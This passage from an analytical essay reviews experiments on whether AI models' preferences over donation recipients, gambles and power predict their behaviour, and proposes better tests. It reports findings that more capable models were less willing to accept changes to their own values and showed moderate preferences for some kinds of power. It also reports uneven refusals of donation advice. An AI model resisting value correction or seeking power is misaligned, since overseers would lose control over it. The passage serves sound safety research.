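Slama and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, found that preferences do predict some behavior. They asked five leading models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time. They also asked the models to rank 36 of these recipients directly, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, they then looked for effects on other tasks:

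| Behavior | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Dividing $100,000 between recipients | Strong in all five models (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear effect in two |
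| Longer tasks requiring several steps | No detectable effect |

The correlations for advice are strong, but they are easy to explain without a drive to bring about any particular outcome. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same opinion about which organization does more good. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own opinions.

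The refusals are more interesting, because nobody had asked the models to treat recipients differently. But the models' preferences might predict the refusals without causing them. For example, a controversial organization might both rank low and trigger the caution that models learn in training.

The performance results are much closer to those of Zhou and Ackerman. Preferences had small and inconsistent effects on reading accuracy and no detectable effect on the longer tasks. Together, the two experiments suggest that preferences affect a model's recommendations more than its performance. The effect on recommendations matters because people ask models for advice about money and careers. But the experiments are weak evidence that a model would put effort into bringing about the outcomes it ranks highly.

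This limits both the alarming and the reassuring inference. Slama and colleagues argue that a model can't strategically pursue bad goals unless its preferences influence its behavior, so a consistent ranking isn't enough to justify alarm. But anyone who dismisses a dangerous-looking ranking as having no effect on behavior can't then rely on a moderate-looking one for reassurance.

### Solving a payoff problem and wanting the payoff

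Choosing the gamble with the higher expected value shows that a model can solve a payoff problem, but not that it wants the payoff. An accountant can work out which of two contracts would earn a client more money without wanting the money, and could just as easily work out which would earn less.

Fish and colleagues found signs of this kind of problem solving. When the prize was $10, models often treated the choice as a math problem and gave the answer that maximized expected value. Models that looked very different in other tests got the same score, and differences appeared only when the researchers raised the stakes to at least $1,000. The small gambles had measured a skill the models shared, so they could not show how the models differed.

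The same distinction applies to the reasoning models that choose almost like payoff maximizers. Training on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to identify the relevant quantity in a question and calculate it. In a question about two gambles, that quantity is usually expected value. A model with no interest in money could therefore become a nearly perfect payoff maximizer in these experiments, and its choices would change just as they would if it had come to want money more.

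Changing the goal helps separate the two explanations. If a prompt asks for the lowest expected payoff, a model that is only solving the problem it was given should switch immediately, while a model with a preference for money would have a reason to resist. The evidence mostly favors problem solving. GPT-3 chose selfishly or fairly depending on the role Horton gave it, and Abels and colleagues found that their personas produced broadly the intended priorities. But Yamin and colleagues found that models were often bad at adopting the costs a user specified in medical decisions. This could reflect a lack of skill, or default priorities that instructions do not fully override.

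A stronger test would make the payoff conflict with the task. For example, researchers could ask a model to write an accurate report but offer it points for making the report worse. A model that only solves the problem it receives would ignore the points. Zhou and Ackerman came close to this test by attaching preferred outcomes to unrelated work, but in their experiment good work and the preferred outcome went together, so the models never had to choose between them.

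### Options that small menus leave out

Even a model that did want more money might want only a limited amount. Most economic experiments can't detect this, because they offer a few modest options. The table compares a risk-neutral chooser who always wants more money with one who values each dollar equally up to $10,000 and has no use for any more:

| Choice | Always wants more | Wants no more than $10,000 |
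|---|---|---|
| $3,500 for certain, or an 80% chance of $5,000 | Gamble | Gamble |
| $10,000 for certain, or a 50% chance of $1 million | Gamble | $10,000 |

Both choosers look like perfect payoff maximizers in the first choice and in any other menu where all amounts are below $10,000. Similarly, one menu is not enough to distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer with a high enough aspiration level. A model's consistent preference for the larger of two small amounts is therefore very weak evidence of what it would do with much larger ones.

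Caution about risk does not show a limit to how much someone wants, either. The logarithmic formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted has diminishing returns, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 lives adds the same utility as going from 10 to 20. Someone with this utility function who already had 1,000 units would refuse an even chance of ending up with 500 or 1,900, although the average is 1,200. They would accept only if the higher amount were above 2,000. But because a logarithm keeps rising forever, the same person would always take more if it were free, however much they already had.

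The formula can't show that a model's desires are endless, though. The researchers fitted it to a limited range of quantities, and a function that leveled off beyond that range could fit the same answers. Extending the curve to extreme quantities assumes that it keeps rising, which is what someone making the alarming inference needs to prove.

Experiments can also leave out extreme methods. Someone choosing between $5,000 and $3,500 has no option to steal the rest of the money. To study this, Mazeika and colleagues labeled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Preferences for other kinds of power were moderately positive and did not change with capability. More capable models were also less willing to accept future changes to their own values. The finding about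 force is reassuring and the one about values is worrying, but both come from choices between descriptions, so they face the same doubts about whether preferences drive behavior. The researchers note that the result about values does not show current models actively resisting change.

### What would make either inference stronger

The reassuring inference also tends to conflate selfishness with maximization. A model could be generous because it was maximizing something other than its own payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns the two players 6 points in total, one-sided defection earns them 5, and mutual defection earns them 2. A model maximizing the combined total would therefore cooperate every time. It would look kind and moderate in this game, even if it would do anything to raise the total in other settings. Humanlike choices are evidence against the hypothesis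 that models pursue their own money payoff in every situation, but they are much weaker evidence against the pursuit of some other quantity.

The alarming inference has the opposite problem, because a limited goal can produce perfectly consistent choices. A model whose only preference was to finish the user's task would never contradict itself. Even this goal might be unsafe, since a model that maximized the probability of having finished could keep checking its work or acquiring resources forever. But that would depend on how the model pursued the goal, which a consistency score does not measure. Greater consistency makes a utility function a better summary of a model's choices, but it does not show whether the function has an upper bound or whether the model would act to increase the function's value.

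A more direct experiment would let a model accumulate something over a long task, without telling it to get as much as possible. The task would need a clear point at which the model had enough, an option to stop without penalty, and ways to get more that required increasingly large sacrifices or drastic steps. Researchers could then change what the model was accumulating and repeat the experiment in unrelated settings. If the model stopped each time it had enough, that would be good evidence of moderation. If it kept pursuing the same quantity in different settings, even when this damaged its assigned task, that would be evidence of an optimizing disposition.
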